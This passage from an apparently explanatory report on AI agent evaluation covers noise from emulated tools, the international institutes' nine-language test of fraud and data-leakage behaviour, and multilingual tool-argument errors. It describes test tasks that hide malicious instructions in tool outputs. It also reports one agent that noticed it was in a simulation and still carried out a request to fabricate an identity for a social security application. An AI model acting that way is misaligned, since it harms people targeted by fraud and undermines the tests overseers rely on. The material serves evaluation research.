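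Repeating the runs and comparing results task by task helps detect smaller differences between agents. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows the size of this effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, for models that get about half of them right. If two models answer different questions once each, their scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If they answer the same questions, 8 points are enough. Also averaging over many answers to each question lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

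HumanEval has no tools, but the same approach works with an emulator. Repeated runs average out the emulator's variation as well as the agent's, provided that each run gets a new version of the tools' world. Only more tasks can reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, since a different set of 156 tasks might have been easier for one of the agents.

### Separating the sources of variation

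Reporting the variation from the agent, the tools, the judge and the choice of tasks separately is useful because an evaluator can't tell what to improve from a single error bar. If most of the variation comes from the judge, the evaluator should grade each run several times, which takes little compute. If it comes from the emulator, a more detailed description of the starting state may help.

*MM-ToolSandBox* does this for the judge. Its full reruns presumably include the judge's variation too, so subtracting the judge's variance from the reruns' variance should leave the variance from the agent and the simulated user. For GPT-5.4, this gives 1.21² − 0.95² = 0.56, or a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. For Kimi 2.6, it gives 0.70² − 0.79² = −0.13, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative.

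Each figure comes from only three runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.95 from three runs is compatible with a true standard deviation of about 0.5 to 6 points. The tools in *MM-ToolSandBox* are also deterministic code, so its figures provide no evidence about emulated outputs.

No published study appears to hold the agent fixed and rerun only the emulator. The closest evidence comes from tests that change another simulated part. *OmniaBench* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, used three language models to play the user. The ranking of the three agents stayed the same, but the standard deviation of their scores averaged 7.24% of the score, or about 3.6 points for an agent that scores 50%. An emulator controls more of what an agent sees than a simulated user does, so its effect could be larger, but that is a guess.

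To run the missing experiment, an evaluator could save five versions of the tools' world for each task and run the same agent five times with each. The evaluator could calculate the variance within versions from runs that share a version, and the variance between versions by taking the variance of the five averages and subtracting a fifth of the variance within versions. In the rent example, the averages would have a variance of 0.09 + 0.15 ÷ 5 = 0.12. The experiment would be straightforward but expensive, since 156 tasks would require 3,900 runs.

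Saved replies won't cover every call, but a detailed starting state, or a list of earlier replies such as Lyu and colleagues use, would keep most of the simulated world the same. Sending the emulator the same calls several times would take less compute, but it would measure only how much the outputs vary, not how that variation affects the score.

### When a difference in scores comes from the setup

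Suppose one model scores 62 on a benchmark and another scores 58. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that this difference supports a conclusion about the models only if everything else was the same or closely matched, including the scaffold, the environment the tools act on, the grading and the budget. If each model had its own scaffold, the scores compare two complete systems. *UniACE* (2026), which presents a framework for running different agent benchmarks in the same way, reaches a similar conclusion from individual cases in which the tool outputs or the scaffold changed the result.

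Giving every agent the same tools doesn't make a comparison fair if the tools' outputs change between runs. Zhu and colleagues compare BrowseComp, where agents search the live web, with BrowseComp-Plus, where they search a fixed collection of documents. On the live web, an agent tested later may fail because a page has disappeared. Zhu and colleagues want models to be compared under matched starting conditions, "not identical trajectories". Besides a fixed collection, they accept seeded simulators and paired live runs as ways to match those conditions.

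Fixed environments can be criticised for leaving out much of what makes real work difficult. Zhu and colleagues reply that live tests measure something different, how a complete system copes with real conditions, and that evaluators can run both. This is reasonable, but a fixed setup can still favour one of the models. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed scaffold can do this, and *Memphis* shows that an emulated world can too. With the hints, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered 9.2 lamps per trial and Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 4.6. Without them, Sol delivered 1.0 and Opus 2.2. Ahmed and Khalil had based the hints on Sol's mistakes and developed the simulator with Sol as the agent, and Sol also simulated the world and graded the results. They warn that the gap between the two models may partly reflect the hints and the different scaffolds.

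The setup may also change over time, for instance when a company retires the emulator model. Zhu and colleagues recommend running a few agents on both the old and new versions of a test. If all their scores shift by about the same amount and their ranking stays the same, the evaluator can link the two sets of results. If some agents gain and others lose, the evaluator should treat the new version as a different test.

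## Why did government institutes write their tools by hand for a nine-language test?

An evaluator who compares an agent in English and in Telugu wants the language to be the only difference between the two tests. In 2025, institutes from eight countries and the European Commission attempted this comparison in nine languages. Some of the tasks they borrowed came with emulated tools, which they replaced with tools written by hand.

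The institutes belong to a network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, the network has ten members and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This was its third joint test. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led a separate part on cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the network first published the findings in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver. The main aim was to learn how to test agents. The published results don't name the models.

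### Tasks, agents and judges

The fraud and leakage part tested two agents. Model A was a larger closed model, and Model B was a smaller open one whose developer supports only three of the nine languages (English, French and Hindi). Model C, a large closed model, and Model D, a smaller open one that officially supported only English, served as judges. People also graded the trajectories, and the pass rates below come from their grades.

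Each language had 156 tasks and 132 tools. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks, and the rest came from public datasets. AgentHarm contains harmful requests to agents, while HarmBench contains harmful requests to chatbots. BrowserART covers harmful behaviour on websites. InjecAgent, like *AgentDojo*, hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Agent-SafetyBench, like ToolEmu, tests agent safety more broadly.

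| Source | Fraud tasks | Leakage tasks | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 28 | 4 | Taken from the dataset and adapted |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 6 | 25 | Taken from the dataset and adapted |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 25 | Written by hand from ToolEmu's specifications |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 25 | Written by hand from InjecAgent's specifications |
| BrowserART | 18 | 0 | Redesigned or reused, because the original has websites instead of tools |
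| *AgentDojo* | 13 | 0 | Taken from the dataset |
| Kenya's institute | 10 | 0 | Written for this test |
| HarmBench | 4 | 0 | Written from scratch or reused |

These numbers add up to 158, two more than the test contained. The chapter on Kiswahili reports 77 fraud tasks instead of 79, so the institutes probably dropped two.

The tasks fall into three groups, and a pass means something different in each:

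- In 93 tasks, the user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes only if it refuses outright. Starting the task and then stopping counts as a failure.
- In 38 tasks, the user's request is harmless, but a tool output contains a malicious instruction. The agent passes if the instruction has no effect. It fails if it refuses the user's own request.
- In 25 tasks, the user's request is harmless but vague or risky, as in the rent task with two people named Maria Santos. The agent passes if it completes the task safely or asks for clarification.

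Singapore's institute ran all the main tests on its own platform, Moonshot. The other institutes translated the tasks and tools and graded the results in one to three languages each.

### The stated reason

Seah and colleagues write that emulating tool calls offered "flexibility", but "the downside was non-deterministic tool outputs". The institutes wanted to evaluate agents consistently across languages, so they wrote the tools by hand.

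The institutes also say they used synthetic tools instead of live ones to avoid unexpected effects in the real world. An emulated tool can't send real money either, so this reason doesn't count against emulation. That leaves consistency as the only argument for writing the tools by hand.

Seah and colleagues don't say which datasets had emulated tools, although ToolEmu was clearly one. The institutes worked from specifications to write the tools for the 50 ToolEmu and InjecAgent tasks, which make up about a third of the test and nearly two thirds of its leakage tasks. A specification describes what a tool should do, but the programmer still has to supply the data, such as two contacts named Maria Santos.

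With an emulator, the Telugu agent might pass only because it saw one Maria and the English agent saw two. Repeating the test many times would average out such accidents, but the institutes ran the main test only once in each language.

Repeating the runs would also not correct for an emulator that is worse in Telugu than in English. Seah and colleagues don't raise this problem, but their results suggest it is real. When Model B worked on Telugu tasks, 52% of its responses were in English. An emulator that did the same might return English names and messages to an agent working in Telugu, and every run would have the same fault. This is arguably a stronger reason to write the tools by hand than the one the institutes gave.

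### How to translate a tool

The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. Most used machine translation for a first draft, which native speakers then corrected. The tasks were fairly easy, but a tool is a piece of code, and changing the wrong word can stop it from working. The institutes agreed to follow the normal coding habits of each language:

- Names of tools and variables stayed in English unless programmers in that language usually translate them, or a translation might expose a weakness.
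- Values that the agent passes to a tool, such as a person's name, changed only where this was realistic. The same change then had to appear in both the task and the tool.
- In the text that explains a tool, the description changed but the keywords stayed the same.

In practice, the rules produced different results in each language. Canada's institute left the explanatory text in English for both Farsi and Telugu, because programmers rarely write it in those languages. An agent working in Farsi therefore read a Farsi request, an English description of the tool and Farsi data. Names of people and places were in Farsi script, while email addresses, passwords and file names stayed in English. Farsi also runs right to left, which made text mixed with code hard for people to check.

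The Hindi version also changed some of the content. It replaced the phone company Safaricom and its payment service M-Pesa, which appear in Kenya's tasks, with Airtel and Airtel Money. It changed some references to IBANs, the international account numbers, to UPI, India's instant payment system. The changes are sensible, but a UPI payment isn't quite the same task as a transfer to an IBAN.

Each translated tool was deterministic within its own language, but the Hindi tool could still behave differently from the English one, depending on the translation.

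### Pass rates

Model A's pass rates ranged from about 33% to 57%, with a mean of about 46%. Model B's ranged from about 14% to 35%, with a mean of about 23%. In the table below, the Japanese and Mandarin figures are weighted averages of the published results for each group of tasks.

| Language | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57 | 24 |
| Farsi | 47 | 21 |
| French | 51 | 35 |
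| Hindi | 48 | 26 |
| Japanese | 52 | 25 |
| Kiswahili | 51 | 20 |
| Korean | 40 | 20 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 39 | 27 |
| Telugu | 33 | 14 |

Model A did better than Model B in every language. It also did best in English, but Model B did best in French.

An overall pass rate hides large differences between the groups of tasks. In English, Model A passed 49% of the harmful requests, 66% of the tasks with hidden instructions and 68% of the vague requests, while Model B passed 33%, 8% and 28%. France's institute concluded that evaluators should look at each group separately.

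Even the English figures vary from chapter to chapter. Model A's overall pass rate in English is 57.1% in the chapter on Farsi, 59.5% in the one on Korean and 60% in the one on French, perhaps because some institutes left out tasks that nobody could grade. The gap is larger for Model B on the 25 vague requests in English. Australia's institute reports a pass rate of 12% (three passes), while Japan's reports 28% (seven). Both figures apparently come from the same trajectories, and deterministic tools can't prevent disagreements of this kind.

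### What went wrong with the tools

One hand-written tool imitated the search function of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On the real site, a search for `user:dev_user` finds that user's work, but the imitation didn't support this syntax. Agents often followed the real site's conventions instead of the tool's rules, so an agent could fail because it knew GitHub well. An emulator that had learned about GitHub in training might have accepted the search.

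Translation caused further failures. Sometimes a name changed in the task but not in the tool, or a value changed in one language but not in another. The institutes reviewed the translated tools by hand but couldn't test every function.

Some tools also failed when the translation was correct. Suppose the Hindi version of the rent task stores the payee's name in Hindi script, and the tool looks for an exact match:

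`payees = {"मारिया सैंटोस": "44719023"}`

`find_payee("Maria Santos")` → no such payee

In both Hindi and Telugu, the tool couldn't find names that an agent had written in the Latin alphabet, even though the agent had understood the request. In one Hindi task, one agent turned the names into English and failed, while another kept them in Hindi and succeeded. Singapore's institute suggests looser matching but notes that this may be hard to build into a tool.

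Kenya's institute reports that many leakage tasks in Kiswahili failed for technical reasons such as file paths that didn't exist. An emulator might well have invented the missing files.

A broken tool can push the pass rate up or down. An agent fails if technical problems keep it from carrying out a vague but harmless request, but it may pass without having resisted anything if a fault stops a hidden instruction from working. Canada's institute suspects that weak technical performance also helped both agents do better in Farsi than in English on tasks with harmless users. It found many more failed tool calls in Farsi and doubts that the agents were more alert to the danger. It expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

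In Telugu, about 14% of Model A's leakage tasks ended in a technical failure, compared with 1.3% in English, a difference of about ten tasks. Even if Model A would otherwise have passed all ten, they would account for only about 6 points of its 24-point gap between English and Telugu. Translation was not the only cause of technical failures, since they also affected about 30% of the English tasks with harmless requests.

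Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. In English, this happened at least twice with Model A and five times with Model B. One task asked the agent to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number. The agent carried out this harmful task despite noticing the simulation, then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues attribute much of this awareness to the design of the tools, but in some cases, including this one, the tools seemed to have nothing to do with it.

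The hidden instructions could be unrealistic too. Some tools placed them in a website's text or a Twitter profile, and agents copied them as ordinary text. An agent that does this passes, but that is little evidence that it would resist a more convincing attack.

The institutes repaired some tools after trial runs but couldn't do so for the whole set.

### Where the judge models disagreed with people

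Seah and colleagues report that, on average across the languages, Model C disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of tasks and Model D on about 28%. The next table shows the percentages for the languages with separate figures for fraud and leakage.

| Language | Model C, fraud | Model D, fraud | Model C, leakage | Model D, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12 | 16 | 20 | 34 |
| French | 10 | 14 | 20 | 34 |
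| Korean | 9 | 16 | 25 | 28 |
| Hindi | 27 | 44 | 25 | 52 |
| Kiswahili | 30 | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 34 | 45 | 52 | 65 |

In Telugu, both judges disagreed with people on 35% to 40% of tasks overall. In Farsi, the figures were 22% for Model C and 27% for Model D.

The main findings list Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili as the languages with the most disagreement, but the chapter on Mandarin gives higher figures than any of these. The institutes may have counted differently. The main calculation leaves out tasks that the human graders couldn't assess, while Australia's institute says such tasks contributed to the disagreement in Mandarin. The table is therefore only a rough guide to how the languages rank.

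Judges were usually more lenient than people. In a typical disagreement, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure, but a judge might pass it because the harm was incomplete. In Mandarin, both judges were stricter than people.

The errors were sometimes large enough to reverse a conclusion. On the English leakage tasks with hidden instructions, human graders passed Model A 84% of the time, while Model C passed it 28% of the time. On the vague English requests, human graders passed Model B 28% of the time, while Model C passed it 72%. A judge can also grade the same conduct differently in two languages. In one of Kenya's fraud tasks, the human graders found that both agents had carried out the harmful request in both English and Telugu, but Model D graded the conduct as a fail in English and a pass in Telugu.

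Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, link these problems to how the institutes divided the work. Singapore's institute ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the grading rules, and no Indian institute helped test Hindi or Telugu. The people best placed to notice a judge's mistakes therefore had the least control over how the judge worked. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the records whether this caused the errors.

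### Did the decision make the comparison reliable?

Hand-written tools removed one source of noise, but each combination of language and model still had only one run. For a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks:

standard error = √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) = 4.0 percentage points

margin for a difference between two languages = 1.96 × √2 × 4.0 = ±11 points

The second line treats the two runs as independent. By this standard, Model A did clearly worse in Korean, Mandarin and Telugu than in English. Its gaps of 5 to 10 points in the other five languages could be due to chance. For Model B, the margin is about 9 points, and only the French and Telugu gaps are slightly larger. With eight comparisons with English, one or two borderline results aren't surprising.

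The institutes used the same tasks in every language, so the true margin may be smaller. Korea's institute matched the English and Korean results task by task:

| | Passed in Korean | Failed in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in English | 62 | 50 |
| Failed in English | 9 | 118 |

There are 239 pairs, more than the number of tasks, so the table apparently combines both agents. The pass rate is 17 points higher in English. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives a margin of error of about ±9 points, but comparing them pair by pair reduces it to about ±6.

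Deterministic tools make it more likely that the English and Korean agents face the same difficulty in each task, which makes the paired comparison more precise, though they don't reduce the 4-point error for a single language. A mistranslated tool undermines this advantage in every run.

The agents' own randomness remained. The cybersecurity part of the same exercise shows how much this can change results. There, two other models attempted each task ten times with a real command line and Python. In one set of 79 tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 39 tasks, and the other model did so for 45. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. If the fraud and leakage tasks vary similarly, a handful of runs per language would have been more informative than one.

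Korea's institute repeated some of the fraud and leakage tests in a side experiment. It ran Model A five times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, used the judge models for grading, and found no significant effect of temperature. The comparison between languages didn't include these extra runs.

The exercise therefore gives a reason for writing tools by hand but doesn't measure the benefit. The institutes didn't run any tasks with emulated tools, so they couldn't say how much noise they had avoided, or whether it would have been larger than the noise from faulty translations. They could have found out by running the 25 ToolEmu tasks several times in two languages with both an emulator and their own tools.

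### Later work by the institutes

Singapore's and Korea's institutes followed up with a smaller test that used more realistic tools. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) explain that earlier joint tests had revealed "incomplete simulation of tools" in existing datasets and that agents were sensitive to obvious simulations. They gave three agents 12 everyday office and personal tasks, such as scheduling a meeting without revealing confidential notes to outsiders, and ran each agent ten times per task.

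The tools ran on widely used server software, some of it adapted for the test. Most servers were local and held invented data, but Korea's institute connected its agents to a real workspace in Slack, the messaging service. The file system and code repository also contained material irrelevant to the task, as real ones do. Agents said they were in a simulation in only one of the 12 tasks, a flight booking on a complicated website.

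Each institute built its own version of the test, and their scores differed. On the six tasks designed in Singapore, the strongest agent was completely correct and safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's version and 35% in Korea's. With 60 runs in each, chance would rarely produce such a large gap. The tools may not be the cause, since the versions also differed in how the agent talked to the simulated user and how long it could work. Even so, deterministic tools and repeated runs within one laboratory don't guarantee that another laboratory will get the same result.

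Singapore AISI now puts more emphasis on fidelity, and its *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to reproduce tool outputs faithfully in the test environment. The network as a whole has not yet published detailed guidance on this. Its first joint guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), excludes agent tests, partly because they raise extra questions about reliability and how to set up the test environment. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

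## What else must match before results in two languages can be compared?

A deterministic tool gives the same reply to the same call, but an agent may not make the same call in Hindi as in English. Suppose a user asks for two seats on the train from Delhi to Jaipur on 14 March, once in each language. The agent understands both requests and chooses the right tool, but it copies the city names as the user wrote them:

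English: `book_train(origin="Delhi", destination="Jaipur", date="2026-03-14", seats=2)`

Hindi: `book_train(origin="दिल्ली", destination="जयपुर", date="2026-03-14", seats=2)`

A strict hand-written tool looks up both cities in a list of English station names. It books the English request and returns "unknown station" for the Hindi one. A lenient emulator recognises दिल्ली as Delhi and confirms both bookings. If the agent gives up after the error, the scores are:

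| Request | Strict hand-written tool | Lenient emulator |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pass | Pass |
| Hindi | Fail | Pass |

Which score is right depends on the real booking service. If the service accepts only English names, Hindi speakers would run into this failure in practice, and the emulator hides it. If it accepts names in both languages, the hand-written tool produces a language gap that the real service wouldn't.

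The effect on a whole test can be large. Suppose the agent passes 80% of tasks when the tool accepts its arguments, and it writes names in Hindi script in 30% of the Hindi tasks. With the emulator, it scores 80% in both languages. With the strict tool, it scores 80% in English and 0.7 × 80 = 56% in Hindi. If it retries with English names after half of the errors, the Hindi score rises to 68%.

### How an emulator can create or hide a gap

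No published study appears to have run the same multilingual test with both emulated tools and tools implemented in code, so the biases described here are inferred rather than measured.

An emulator can hide a gap by accepting arguments that the real service would reject, as in the train example. It may also be inconsistent, accepting दिल्ली in one run and rejecting it in the next.

The emulator can create a gap in scores between two languages by writing worse outputs in one of them. In Telugu, for example, it might return lists that contain English names or contradict its earlier replies. The agent would then lose marks for the emulator's errors, or gain them if an error made the task easier.

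A cache that requires an exact match, like the one in StableToolBench, can add a third bias. If English runs filled the cache, an agent working in English gets mostly stored replies, some of them from the real service. An agent working in Hindi gets a stored reply only when the arguments contain nothing to translate, such as a date or a flight number, and its other calls go to the emulator. The evaluator would then be comparing an agent that gets mostly stored replies with one that gets mostly newly emulated replies.

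These biases can also cancel out. If an emulator accepts faulty Hindi arguments but writes poor Hindi lists, an agent might get the same score in both languages, so equal scores don't prove that the emulator behaves the same way in both. To check, an evaluator can send the emulator matching calls in both languages, repeating each call several times from the same starting state, and compare the facts and errors in the replies.

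### Which language should the arguments be in?

In *Lost in Execution*, Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) tested how language models fill in tool arguments when the request isn't in English. They translated single requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria. The tools' names, their descriptions and the expected arguments stayed in English. A program checked whether each call matched the expected one exactly. The test didn't run the tools, so a model never saw an error message and couldn't correct its call.

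The study shows its results in charts. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the study, gives the numbers for five models. The table shows the percentage of calls with errors.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
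| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 4.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |

Each language has 200 tasks. If we treat the results in two languages as independent, GPT-5's 15-point increase from English to Chinese is well outside the margin of error of about ±8 points. Its 6.5-point increase from English to Igbo is within the margin of about ±7 points.

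In most of the extra errors in Chinese and Hindi, as in the train example, the model chose the right tool and understood the request but passed a value in the user's language. In Igbo, the models rarely copied words from the request but misunderstood it more often.

GPT-5 made more errors in Hindi than in Igbo under exact matching, but a lenient emulator could well reverse that order. It would accept many of the calls that failed in Hindi, though it couldn't correct an agent's misunderstanding of a request in Igbo.

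Exact matching also counts some harmless differences as errors. A natural translation of "queen-size bed" may say "large bed", and a model that then passes "large bed" fails, though a real hotel search might well accept either phrase. Rewording the English requests also raised the error rate, so part of the gap between languages comes from wording, not language.

To separate trouble understanding a language from trouble with the format of arguments, Luo and colleagues also translated the requests but left the argument values in English. This removed many of the errors, and some models, including GPT-5, in some cases did at least as well as they did in English. An evaluator can use the same method to find out whether an agent has trouble with the language or only with the format.

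Three simple remedies worked less well. Telling the models to pass all values in English reduced the errors, but the models didn't always do it. Translating the arguments after the model had written them also helped, and translating the whole request into English first generally helped more. None of the remedies raised performance to the English level, partly because translation changed the exact wording. For Igbo, they helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

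At Amazon, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, treat the opposite behaviour as the mistake. Their rule is:

lang(v) = lang(u)

An argument value taken from the user's request must be in the same language as the request, unless the tool's documentation requires another. In one example, a Spanish speaker orders food, and the model chooses the right tool but writes the order in English, so the order fails.

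Both studies adapted the same English benchmark, but an agent that always writes its arguments in English would do well in one and badly in the other. The agent can know which rule applies only if the tool's documentation states it. If the documentation for `book_train` specified "station name in English", the failed Hindi booking would clearly be the agent's fault. Without that instruction, the test partly measures whether the agent guesses the rule correctly.

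The size of the problem also depends on what the arguments contain. In the benchmark that Chauhan and colleagues translated, only 832 turns, or about 16%, either had an argument that needed translating or led a model to use the wrong language. Tests full of names and free text will therefore show larger gaps than tests that mostly use codes and dates. Chauhan and colleagues score the choice of tool, the completeness of the arguments and their language separately, so an evaluator can see how many calls fail only because of language.

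### Keeping translated tasks equivalent

Three large agent tests from 2026 translate the data inside the tools as well as the user's request. All three use tools that run as code. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta, 2026) translates a test that takes place on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) adapts the successor to *τ-bench* for languages used in Southeast Asia. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines tasks from four existing agent tests.

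| Source | Tasks | Languages, including English | How the tools stay equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caciolai and colleagues | 640 | 11 | Identifiers and timestamps don't change, and a table of terms fixes how each name is translated |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 278 | 6 | Software converts the agent's arguments to English, runs the original code and translates the reply |
| Kuang and colleagues | 699 | 23 | Identifiers, codes and dates don't change, and a name that appears in several places gets a single translation |

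If the train test used it, the conversion from SEATauBench would change दिल्ली to "Delhi" before the booking code ran. Both requests would then succeed on every run, as long as the city was on the list of known values. But if the real service rejects Hindi names, the conversion would hide that problem, just as a lenient emulator would.

Kuang and colleagues check their translations by having three language models carry out the same actions in the original and translated versions and compare the tool outputs, state changes and grades. Human reviewers then decide which of the reported differences are real faults. In a trial with 40 tasks translated into Chinese, translating each piece of text separately left broken references in eight tasks, such as a product with one name in the request and another in the database. The full process left broken references in one task. It also eliminated differences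 in behaviour between the two versions, which had affected two tasks, but used 3.35 times as many tokens.

Forty tasks are too few to show that such differences have disappeared. Even if 7% of all tasks still had one, a sample of 40 would contain none about 5% of the time. Faults may also be more common in languages such as Lao or Burmese, which models generally translate less well than Chinese.

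When Nguyen and colleagues checked their translations, they found that 2,849 of 14,890 entries in customers' orders (19%) used a different product name from the shop's catalogue. They corrected these names in a later release, but their published scores come from the uncorrected version. When everything was in another language, the shop tasks were the hardest for all three agents. Qwen3-235B fell from 59% in English to 25%. The mismatched names may have contributed, but the study didn't test this.

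They also translated the test one part at a time. The average pass rate was 62% in English, 61% when only the conversation was in another language, 55% when only the tool descriptions were, and 51% when everything was. The 55% figure covers two agents instead of three, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Translating the descriptions didn't change the code behind the tools, so the wording of a tool's description may affect a score even if the tool always behaves the same way. If an evaluator translates the descriptions for one language but leaves them in English for another, the two tests differ both in the language of the conversation and in whether the descriptions are translated.

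### How much of the gap comes from translation

Caciolai and colleagues tried to separate translation faults from agent failures. They ran each task three times and counted how many tasks an agent solved at least once. By this measure, their seven agents scored 8.8 to 18.4 points lower on average in the ten other languages than in English.

Caciolai and colleagues then examined failed runs by one of the agents, Claude Opus 4.7, and, where possible, compared them with successful English runs of the same tasks. A language model assigned a cause to each failure, and human reviewers agreed with it in 128 of 140 cases. The researchers attribute 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to translation and 10% to grading. Claude's gap on single runs was 14.0 points, so these shares are roughly 7.8, 4.8 and 1.4 points.

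The share of failures attributed to translation depends heavily on which failures the evaluator examines. A translation fault that makes a task impossible causes the agent to fail every time, whereas the agent's own mistakes often affect only some runs. If Caciolai and colleagues had looked only at tasks that Claude always solved in English and never solved in the other language, they would have attributed about 55% of the failures to translation and 33% to the agent.

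They also estimate that translation made 6.4% of task-language combinations impossible to solve. They describe this as a limit on how much translation faults affected the benchmark, but it covers only tasks that Claude never solved in that language. A fault can also make a task harder without making it impossible. On tasks that Claude solved in some runs, they attribute 12% of the failures to translation.

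Even a correct translation can lose information. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian have no equivalent of "the" and often don't mark plurals. An Indonesian request to delete the "pesan" from Maria could mean one message or several. The linguists who studied Claude's runs found that such missing cues led it to take actions the user hadn't asked for. Even if a hand-written tool carries out the extra deletions correctly, the results aren't directly comparable, because the agent working in English never faced the same ambiguity.

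The grading needs checking in each language too. The original judge's instructions contained only English examples, so the judge could reject a correct message in another language. Caciolai and colleagues rewrote the instructions and compared the judge's verdicts with human ones using Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the runs where the judge's verdict mattered, κ ranged from 0.89 in Turkish to 0.97 in English and Mandarin. The non-English runs were translations of English ones, so the judge may do less well on messages that agents write directly in those languages.

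### Searches and token limits

Hand-written tools can treat languages differently even when the translation is right. In one set of BabelArena tasks, the agent has to fill a shopping cart. The search tool ranks products by how many words they share with the query, so its results depend on the agent choosing the right words in the right script. In the eight languages with the least training data, such as Telugu and Belarusian, 54% to 69% of searches found nothing, depending on the agent, compared with 6% to 17% in English.

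In one Telugu task, the agent Qwen-3.8-Max first searched in English, which matched nothing in the Telugu catalogue. It eventually found the same four products as in the English version, but needed 201 tool calls instead of 25. The pass rate doesn't show this difference because the agent passed in both languages, but with a limit of 100 calls it would have failed in Telugu.

Search engines in many real shops match different forms of a word, and some match translations, so the tool's stricter matching may account for part of the extra work. An emulator might have found the products on the first try, which would have hidden the agent's mistake of searching a Telugu catalogue in English.

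The same text also takes more tokens in some languages than in others. In another part of BabelArena, agents working in these eight languages processed 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens as in English, over about the same number of turns. A token limit can therefore end a run sooner in one language than in another. When Caciolai and colleagues limited open models to 131,000 tokens, up to 44% of Hindi runs and 34% of Japanese runs were cut short. They used a higher limit to rescore the runs that had failed for this reason.

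If an emulator's prompt included earlier calls only up to a fixed number of tokens, the record of a payment would drop out sooner in Telugu than in English, because the same text usually takes more tokens in Telugu. The emulator might then write the wrong balance.

Problems with the language of arguments seem to matter less in these longer tests than in Luo and colleagues' single calls. Kuang and colleagues had a language model classify the main cause of each of 1,600 failed runs in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. For each agent, the model attributed only 3% to 5% of failures to a cause explicitly related to language, most often a misused tool. These agents were newer than the ones Luo and colleagues tested, and they could read an error and try again. However, a quarter of the runs were in English, and the classification would not count an unproductive loop of searches as a language failure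 even if the loop began with a query in the wrong language.

### When a language model plays the user

Both BabelArena and SEATauBench use a language model to play the user, so results can vary between runs even though the tools are code.

The simulated user can also be less reliable in some languages. In SEATauBench, a judge model found critical errors by the simulated user, such as departing from its assigned goal, in 21% of English runs. Depending on the language, the rate was 22% to 28% when only the conversation was in another language, and 23% to 31% when everything was in another language.

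The highest of these rates is about ten points above the English one, while the agents' average pass rate fell by 11 points between English and the fully translated version. These figures don't show that the simulated user caused the fall, because an agent may fail for its own reasons in a run where the user also makes a mistake. The judge may also be less accurate in Thai than in English. Still, the simulated user's mistakes may explain some of the agents' apparent weakness. The result makes it more likely that an emulator would write worse outputs in some languages, since it too is a language model generating part of the agent's environment.

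The data leakage test by Singapore's and Korea's institutes shows what can go wrong with a simulated user, though it didn't compare languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the early results, from 660 runs on 11 tasks.

Both institutes had a language model play the user but connected it differently. In Singapore's version, the agent and the user took turns. In Korea's version, as Baek and colleagues explain, the user was a tool called `ask_user`, so an agent that never called it would get no further information.

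The simulated users sometimes made up details or asked for additional actions, which misled the agents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute calls them "an additional source of inconsistency and hallucination". Baek and colleagues also report that the simulated user sometimes swapped roles with the agent. Giving it more information about the task made it invent fewer details, much as a detailed starting state helps an emulator.

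The strongest agent was completely correct and safe in 39% of Singapore's runs but only 8% of Korea's. For the weakest agent, 26% of the safety criteria in Singapore's runs and 82% in Korea's couldn't be applied because the agent never reached the step where it might have leaked something. The institutes attribute the score differences to the setup and scaffolding, and the results don't show how much the simulated user contributed.

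If one institute had tested only in Korean and the other only in English, the 31-point difference could easily have looked like a language gap. In the nine-language test, Singapore's institute avoided this problem by running the main tests in every language on its own platform.

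## What do hand-written tools cost, and what lies between the two?

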